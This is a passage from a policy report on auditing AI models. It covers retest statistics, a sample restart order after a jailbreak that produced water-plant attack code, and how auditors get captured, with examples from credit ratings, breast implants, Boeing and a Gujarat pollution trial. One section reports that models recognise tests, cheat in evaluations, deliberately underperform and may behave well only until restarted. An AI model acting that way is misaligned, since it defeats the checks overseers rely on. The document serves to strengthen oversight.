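The calculation also depends heavily on the trials being independent. Sending one prompt 3,000 times mostly measures how the model handles that prompt. The 60 water-plant attempts covered only six controllers, so if the model always treats a given controller the same way, the attempts are closer to six trials than to 60. Testers should vary the controller, the wording, the language and the excuse for asking. Even then, the upper bound applies only to the kinds of attack they thought to try.

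### Retesting until the model passes

An unsafe model can pass a test by luck. If it has a 5% chance of passing each retest, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent retests (1 − 0.95^10), even if the developer has fixed nothing.

A regulator can limit the number of retests and make each one harder. To keep the chance that an unfit model passes by luck at about 5% over ten retests, each retest can give it only a 0.5% chance. That takes about 5,300 clean attempts per retest instead of 3,000. If only three retests are allowed, about 4,100 clean attempts in each is enough.

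The harder test will also reject some models that meet the standard. A model that fails once in 10,000 attempts is ten times better than the standard of 1 in 1,000, but it has only about a two-in-three chance of completing 4,100 attempts without a failure. This is a good reason to allow more than one retest. The developer should still have to explain what it changed between retests, and the final report should list every retest, including any the developer abandoned halfway.

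### Why fixing the reported fault proves little

A developer can train a new filter on the bypass an auditor happened to find until the filter blocks it almost every time, but the underlying weakness may remain. Asking for the same attack code in a different language, or as part of a training exercise, might still work. The 99% figure for Fable 5's new filter therefore doesn't show that the underlying weakness is fixed.

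Search time can be tested in much the same way as the failure rate. Suppose that two specialists need nine days on average to find a bypass if the repair has left the weakness in place, and that their chance of success is the same every day. They would still find nothing in nine days about 37% of the time, so one fruitless nine-day search is rather weak grounds for restarting. If three pairs of specialists each searched independently for nine days, the chance that all three would find nothing falls to about 5%.

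The specialists should also test the version that customers will use, on the real service, rather than rely on a laboratory copy. The Boeing computers started in a simulator but failed in an aircraft. Similarly, an AI filter can work in a test environment but be missing from one route to the public model, as Anthropic's biological-weapon filters were missing from its contractors' platforms.

### Models that recognise a test

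Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to emit less pollution in tests than on the road. Perez points out that people planned that deception, whereas a capable AI system may work against a test on its own initiative. He cites a July 2026 report by Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat in evaluations and that none reliably admitted it. He also cites experiments showing that models can deliberately underperform on tests of their abilities.

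A model that recognises a retest could behave well until its developer restarts it. Suppose it recognises 90% of 3,000 trials. Only the other 300 show how it acts when it takes the situation to be real, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. Even this bound may be too low, because the tests it fails to recognise may differ from the situations that matter most. Testers may also misjudge which trials it recognised, since a model's written reasoning does not always show this.

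How much it matters that a model recognises a test depends on the finding and the repair. In the water-plant case, a separate filter works the same way whether or not the model recognises the test. If the developer instead trained the model to refuse, recognition could make the repair look better than it is. Recognition could invalidate the retest if the original finding was that the model deceives its developer or acts without permission.

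Testers can make it harder for a model to recognize a test by replaying real tasks and mixing their tests into ordinary traffic. They can also examine the model's internal activity for signs that it treats tests differently, though this method is still imperfect. Neither method guarantees that the model will behave as well after the restart as it did in testing. A regulator should therefore limit what a returning agent can reach, for example by withholding internet access and payment tools, and keep monitoring it in real use.

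### A model restart order

The following order is for the water-plant jailbreak and assumes that a regulator has the power to issue it. If no regulator has that power, a developer could agree to the same terms in a settlement, as Abbott did. The 4,100 attempts and the three nine-day searches come from the calculations above, and the other numbers are judgements that a regulator could reasonably change.

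1. Scope. The developer must immediately block requests for code that controls or attacks industrial equipment. The block covers every public and partner version of the model, and any other model with the same faulty safeguard. All other uses may continue.
2. Duration. This order lapses after 14 days unless the regulator confirms the finding in writing and gives the developer the evidence. A confirmed order lasts until the regulator lifts it.
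3. Repair. The developer must explain why the safeguard failed and what it has changed.
4. Testers. The original auditor will carry out the retest with a second team that had no part in the finding or the repair. They will use the version intended for customers, through accounts that the developer cannot identify. The developer's staff may not attend.
5. Pass mark. The model must produce no working attack code in 4,100 varied attempts on at least 50 types of controller. Three pairs of specialists must each search for nine days without finding a new bypass. The model must also answer at least 95% of a fixed set of harmless maintenance requests, so that the developer cannot pass by blocking everything.
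6. Test recognition. If the model refuses and there are signs that it recognised the test, the testers must replace that attempt. If it produces attack code, the failure counts whether or not it recognised the test.
7. Repeats. The developer may have three retests and must make a new repair before each repeat. The regulator will publish every result. After a third failure, the block becomes permanent for this model.
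8. Decision. The head of the regulator will decide within ten business days of receiving the testers' report, and will publish the reasons. Silence is not permission. If the deadline passes, the developer may ask a court to order a decision.
9. Stages. For the first 30 days, only verified staff of water utilities and controller manufacturers may make the blocked requests. The testers will send another 1,000 attempts through such accounts. If none produces attack code, the developer may lift the block for everyone.
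10. New halt. The developer must restore the block within four hours if anyone demonstrates a working bypass, or if the filter or its logs stop working. It has 24 hours to check any other credible report, and must restore the block if it cannot rule the report out. It must also repeat the retest before it releases a new version of the model or the filter.
11. Changes. The regulator may relax a condition only in writing. It must either name the new evidence that justifies the change or state that it is accepting more risk because of the cost of the halt.
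12. End. The testers will repeat their search after six and 12 months. The order ends after the second search if no new halt has occurred.

If the three pairs of specialists worked at the same time, utilities could regain full use of the model a little over three weeks after a successful repair. An order for an agent that had acted without permission would need a different fifth clause and probably much longer stages, because a model that recognises tests could pass any number of them.

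## Keeping audits honest

The restart order for the water-plant model works only if the testers report what they find. A team that hopes for the developer's next contract could test the model on easier controllers, or accept an excuse for a suspicious result, and still report 4,100 clean attempts. Auditor capture means an auditor serves the interests of the firm it audits because it depends on that firm for money, access or future work. Outsiders have trouble detecting it because a captured auditor's clean report looks just like an honest one.

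### How a developer gains influence over its auditor

In most audit markets, the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that earns a third of its income from one client will be reluctant to fail that client's main product. The client can also look for a lenient auditor before signing a contract, a practice known as auditor shopping. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the result, but a developer there can still hire a different auditor the next year.

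AI developers also have influence over audits because nobody can audit a closed model without their help. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially affect the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments, usually under contracts that the public never sees. A developer could allow three weeks for work that needs ten, or offer its flagship product but not a riskier internal model. It could also refuse to approve an embarrassing paragraph. An auditor that takes no money from the developer may still soften a report for fear of losing access.

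Developers and auditors also hire from the same small group of specialists. An evaluator who expects to apply for a job at a company has a personal reason to stay on good terms with it. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction. But the field changes so fast that a specialist who spent two years away from frontier models would return with outdated knowledge.

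An auditor can favour a client without being bribed. An audit involves dozens of judgement calls, and an auditor who leans slightly towards the client in each of them may never notice.

### A race between two auditors

In a hypothetical market, 80 AI products need an audit every year, and half have a serious flaw in any given year. A strict auditor finds every flaw in the products it examines, and a lenient one finds one in five. Both charge $600,000 and start with 40 clients. A client that fails with the strict auditor moves to the lenient one the next year, and nobody moves the other way.

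| Year | Strict auditor's clients | Strict auditor's income | Flaws the strict auditor finds | Flaws the lenient auditor finds | Flaws nobody finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | $24 million | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 20 | $12 million | 10 | 6 | 24 |
| 3 | 10 | $6 million | 5 | 7 | 28 |

By the fourth year the strict auditor has five clients left and must either close or become lenient. Neither auditor has falsified anything.

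Developers have a much stronger incentive to shop for a lenient auditor once a bad report can stop a product. A developer that doesn't know whether its product is flawed has a 50% chance of failing with the strict auditor and a 10% chance with the lenient one. If a failure costs $500,000 in repairs and embarrassment, choosing the strict auditor costs the developer $200,000 more on average, which a careful company might accept. If a failure means a 14-day halt for a model that earns $55 million a day, the average difference is $308 million, about 500 times the audit fee. A legislature that lets audits trigger halts should therefore change how auditors get work at the same time.

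The example assumes that clients only want a pass. Some may prefer the strict auditor because their own customers trust its certificate more. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) mentions some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in a badly corrupted market for pollution audits.

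Reputation works best at keeping safety testers honest when the buyer is also the person in danger. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, uses this to explain why manufacturers can pay Underwriters Laboratories, the American product tester, without ruining its standards, since people who buy electrical appliances don't want them to cause a fire at home. But the people harmed by an AI system, such as the residents of a town whose water supply is poisoned, may never have bought anything from its developer.

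### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid a rating agency, usually Moody's, Standard & Poor's or Fitch, to grade them. Many investors could buy only highly rated securities, so a poor grade could stop a sale, much as a bad audit might stop a model's deployment. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and then hire the one that indicated the highest grade.

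In 2006, Moody's gave its top grade to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities with that grade that year later lost it.

Honest error explains part of this, because the agencies' models underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once. But two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that money mattered too. In one, an agency's monitoring staff judged complex securities more accurately than the staff who dealt with new business, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The other compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

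New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies in 2008 that required banks to pay for a rating upfront, which made shopping around for a favorable one less rewarding. In 2010 Congress created an office at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to inspect the agencies every year. Standard & Poor's paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle government claims over its ratings. The Senate had voted in 2010 for a board to assign agencies to securities, but the final law left that decision to the SEC, which never set up such a system, and issuers still choose and pay for most ratings.

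### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. European law required an outside body to check PIP's quality system, so PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit beforehand. It never examined the business records, which might have revealed the purchases of industrial silicone, and never had an implant tested.

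French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusually many ruptures. At least 300,000 women around the world had received PIP implants.

TÜV replied that PIP had deceived it, which was true, and that the rules did not require it to test implants. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice agreed that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, though they had to act on evidence that a device might be faulty. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal nevertheless found TÜV negligent. Unlike the credit ratings failure, this one could have happened even if TÜV had no wish to please its client, because TÜV checked what PIP chose to show it. A limited audit of an AI developer could fail in the same way.

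EU law now requires surprise visits to makers of medical devices at least once every five years, with tests of product samples. The European Commission and national authorities also tightened their supervision of certifiers, and many stopped certifying devices. By 2023 the rest could not handle all the devices that needed new certificates, so the EU extended its deadlines to 2027 and 2028 to prevent shortages.

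### Boeing's own inspectors

The FAA lets selected Boeing employees do much of its certification work because the agency has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner and Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best. But these employees represent the regulator while Boeing decides their pay and promotion.

The House committee that investigated the 737 MAX after its grounding obtained a 2016 survey in which 39% of the Boeing representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The committee also learned that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS software activated unexpectedly in a simulator, a result the pilot considered catastrophic. Several representatives knew about the test, but none told the FAA.

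A December 2020 law required the FAA to approve each new representative individually and allowed fines for managers who interfere with the representatives' work. In February 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and layoff rankings. A developer's internal safety team is in much the same position, whereas the METR researchers who work inside Anthropic have a different employer, which decides their pay.

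### How AI evaluators get their money and access

Leading evaluators fund their work in quite different ways. METR's funding comes from donations, apart from a small contract with the EU's AI Office. It has not accepted money from AI companies, cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, and promises to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove. But developers give METR a significant amount of free model use, which it needs for its evaluations and other research. A developer unhappy with a report could make METR's work much harder by withdrawing that access.

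METR's founder, Beth Barnes, describes a related hiring problem in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*. To judge a developer's increasingly complicated safety arguments, METR needs people who might otherwise work for that developer, so the nonprofit has to compete for staff with some of the best-funded companies in the world.

Apollo Research asks its clients for a fair market price. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses any fee that depends on the outcome, accepts no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer away from that developer's evaluation. It also promises to help prevent a "race to the bottom" in evaluation quality. These rules are sensible, but a client can still choose another evaluator.

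In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it would become a public benefit corporation, a company with a declared public purpose, and would set up a separate team to build safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents. If Apollo audited a developer that used this software, it might have to report that its own product had failed. Accountants had a similar conflict when they sold consulting to the companies they audited, and US law has restricted that since 2002. Separating the teams helps, but a ban on selling these products to companies Apollo evaluates would be clearer.

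Auditors that rely on donations also depend on their funders, but donors have less to gain from a clean report. A donor may still have strong views about AI, or investments in it, so outsiders need to know who gives how much. METR's funding statement lists many donors but no amounts. The research group Epoch AI's *Support us* is a better model because it lists the date and size of each donation of at least $70,000, including one of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

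A September 2026 post listed on Apollo Research's blog calls for evaluators to have the same access as employees, because tests of a finished model can miss what happened during training. Evaluators would see more, but they would also have more to lose if the company ended the arrangement, and they would spend their days with the people whose work they were judging. Employee-level access therefore makes it more important that someone other than the developer can decide when the evaluators leave.

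### Licensed verifiers in competition

Several American proposals would build on this market by licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that check AI models or developers under government authority. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, explains in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that government would set the safety outcomes and competing expert organizations would verify whether AI systems achieve them. Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it accepts no corporate donations.

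The case for competition among verifiers is that officials usually know less about AI than the people who build it, and detailed rules go out of date quickly. A verifier that invents a faster way to detect hidden capabilities could win clients from one that still uses last year's tests. A single government tester would have less reason to improve, and any danger its method couldn't detect would be missed in every model.

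Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks the same competition would reward leniency, as it did among credit-rating agencies. He is especially critical of schemes in which a certificate protects a developer from lawsuits. *Liability for Misuse of Models* summarises a version by the policy writer Dean Ball, in which developers could choose to be certified and would then be protected from liability when customers misuse their models. Such protection gives a developer a reason to do whatever earns the certificate but little reason to reduce any other risk.

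Both arguments can be right because they concern different customers. Verifiers will compete on accuracy if whoever chooses them wants it. Insurers and regulators usually do, but a developer facing a $770 million halt may not.

States have started cautiously. Fathom reports that Connecticut will approve up to five IVOs in a pilot that includes a university evaluation, and that certified companies will be able to use their certification as evidence in civil lawsuits. This protects companies less than a liability shield would, since a court can still find them liable. Virginia has ordered a study of the model, according to Fathom (2026). California's SB 813, which would have offered a shield, failed.

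The most detailed federal plan is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The steps would be much faster than in Illinois:

1. The IVO reports at least every six months, and sends the report to the department and the developer at the same moment.
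2. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will carry out the recommended corrections.
3. The IVO has seven days to give its opinion on whether this is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the department a summary that includes this opinion.

If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Any suspension order would have to state the conditions for lifting it.

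The bill does less to curb IVOs' incentive to please the developers they audit. Developers would choose their own IVOs, and most conflict-of-interest rules would come later, in regulations. A licensed IVO would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent, but it could only recommend changes. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's introduction on July 23 and its referral to committee.

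### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from a two-year randomised trial that Duflo and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants there have had to submit yearly audits since 1996, and the plants hired and paid the auditors themselves.

On paper, the old system had good safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, and a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

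The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 240 of them nothing changed. The other 233 got new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
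- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these back-checks most closely earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but back-checks at the same plants found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

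The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, though some continued. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firms reported more honestly at the plants with the new ones, so the drop cannot be explained by better auditors choosing to join the trial. This finding also counts against the view, proposed by the psychologist Max Bazerman and colleagues, that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are close to a client.

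Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group inflate that figure, which drops to about 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the cuts came from the dirtiest plants.

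The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants seem to have cleaned up where an honest report was likely to bring one of these penalties. An accurate audit of an AI developer may likewise change very little if a bad result has no consequences.

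Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't tell which one had the most effect. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they did not randomise its timing. The trial was also too short to show whether auditors and back-checkers would eventually collude. They estimated benefits of about $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

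A second team can repeat a chimney reading with the same instrument, but AI audits would be harder to check because two honest teams looking for a jailbreak may get different results. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms, while only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as they would with a frontier model. A second team could still check much of an AI audit by rerunning the water-plant attempts or reading the same logs, though it couldn't check a judgement about whether the remaining risk is acceptable in the same way.

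### Which remedies would help

Licensing auditors does little by itself. The US government had recognised the big rating agencies, Germany had authorised TÜV Rheinland, and Gujarat had certified its auditors. Licensing can keep out incompetent firms, and it gives auditors something to lose, but only if somebody checks their work. Weil objects that a government able to second-guess the verifiers would hardly need them. But the government may only need to check a sample, as in the Gujarat trial, because repeating a fifth of the readings takes far fewer people than taking all of them.

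Rotating auditors limits how long a client can reward a friendly one, but Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop the false reports, because plants could choose the next auditor too. In AI, each new team would also need months to learn the developer's systems. If a public body assigned the auditor for three years and the developer could not end the contract early, the auditor would have time to learn those systems and would not need to please the developer to be renewed.

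Paying AI auditors centrally looks affordable. Developers could pay a levy into a fund that pays auditors a fixed fee. Repeating a fifth of a $600,000 audit would add about $120,000, less than Anthropic earned in a minute in the third quarter of 2026. But whoever runs the fund would have considerable power, and developers would lobby over the appointment.

Courts punish careless auditors, but slowly. The decision against TÜV came 11 years after inspectors discovered the fraud. Weil prefers to make AI developers buy liability insurance, so that insurers pay for harm done by models they have approved. Insurers then have a reason to judge the risk accurately, because they lose money if they underestimate it and clients if they exaggerate it. Insurers paid for honest tests of electrical equipment in the 1890s for this reason, and car insurers fund crash tests today.

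Insurance would work better for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face than for catastrophes. Weil acknowledges that an insurer facing trillions of dollars in claims would go bankrupt long before paying them, so it has little reason to worry about the difference between a huge disaster and an even bigger one. He would keep public oversight for extreme risks and might make all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do. That would give each developer a financial interest in its competitors' safety.

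Public auditors don't depend on developers for business. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) argues that independent evaluations are more legitimate when evaluators have no conflicts of interest, including in choosing which risks to examine. But a government may have its own reasons to want a clean result, such as national prestige or competition with China. It can also silence its own testers, as officials reportedly did with CAISI in June. A public body can also depend on the company it oversees, as the FAA did on Boeing's staff.

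Someone can also inspect the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" for AI, similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board sets standards for auditors, examines their work and can fine or ban them. In 2023 its inspectors found serious gaps in 46% of the audits they reviewed, although they deliberately pick many of the riskier ones. Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors whom the board could inspect with others whose governments kept its inspectors out. Those open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. The two groups differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial, but it is consistent with the trial's findings.

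Guaranteed access would take away the developer's easiest way to punish an auditor. The FRONTIER Act would entitle IVOs to access staff, systems and unredacted records, and their reports would have to describe any material limit on what they could see. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends a shared set of access levels with common security controls, which would make it harder for a developer to invent a new security objection for each audit. Auditors still have to use the access they have. TÜV, for example, could have asked for PIP's purchase records but did not.

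The FRONTIER Act would also provide a limited check on audits by letting the Commerce Department order a further assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. A developer or its auditor could usually guess when this was likely, for example after an incident. It would be much harder to prepare if the department chose a team to retest a random fifth of all findings.

### Auditors who fail everything

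Remedies that punish auditors for missed flaws can make them too strict. An auditor who fails every product can never be blamed for passing a dangerous one. In the invented market, such an auditor would catch all 40 flawed products but needlessly halt the 40 sound ones, and clients couldn't tell from the results which products were flawed.

The FRONTIER Act could encourage auditors to report too many weaknesses. An independent verification organisation (IVO) would have to lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer then failed to carry out. The safest report for the IVO would therefore list every weakness an expert could imagine. Busy officials might stop reading such reports and miss a serious weakness, such as a jailbreak that could help someone attack a water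 plant.

The best protection is to check reports that fail a system as well as those that pass it. The second team could retest a random share of the failures, and the regulator could publish how often each auditor raised a false alarm and how often it missed a real fault. Auditors could then lose part of an accuracy bonus for either kind of error. Deeper access also helps, because an auditor who can read the logs has less reason to assume the worst.

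### Too few people

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the largest developers, although industry critics have already attacked the "aggressive auditing regime" in the draft federal legislation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Qualified people are much scarcer. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the time between major model releases at roughly 110 days. At that pace, six developers would produce about 20 releases a year. If every audit occupied eight specialists for three months, the work would need 40 full-time specialists, plus another eight to back-check a fifth of it. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff, most of whom have other research to do.

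Gomez and colleagues suggest a way to stretch the supply of auditors. They divide audits into those of the model, the systems around it and the company's governance. Audits of the model need the rarest skills, cost the most and go out of date fastest. Ordinary security auditors can check access controls and logs, and ordinary governance auditors can check whether anyone overruled the safety committee. By auditing Anthropic's contractor platforms, people who knew nothing about neural networks might have noticed that the biological-weapon filters were off.

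Some of the specialists regulators lack work for the developers. A regulator could borrow them to test a competitor's model, but they would learn the competitor's secrets and might profit from a harsh verdict. Requiring a long cooling-off period between working for a developer and auditing would solve this, but it would leave the regulator with no one to send. Until there are more auditors, regulators may do better to accept recent employees of developers, publish where they used to work, keep them off their former employers' audits and have someone else repeat part of their work.
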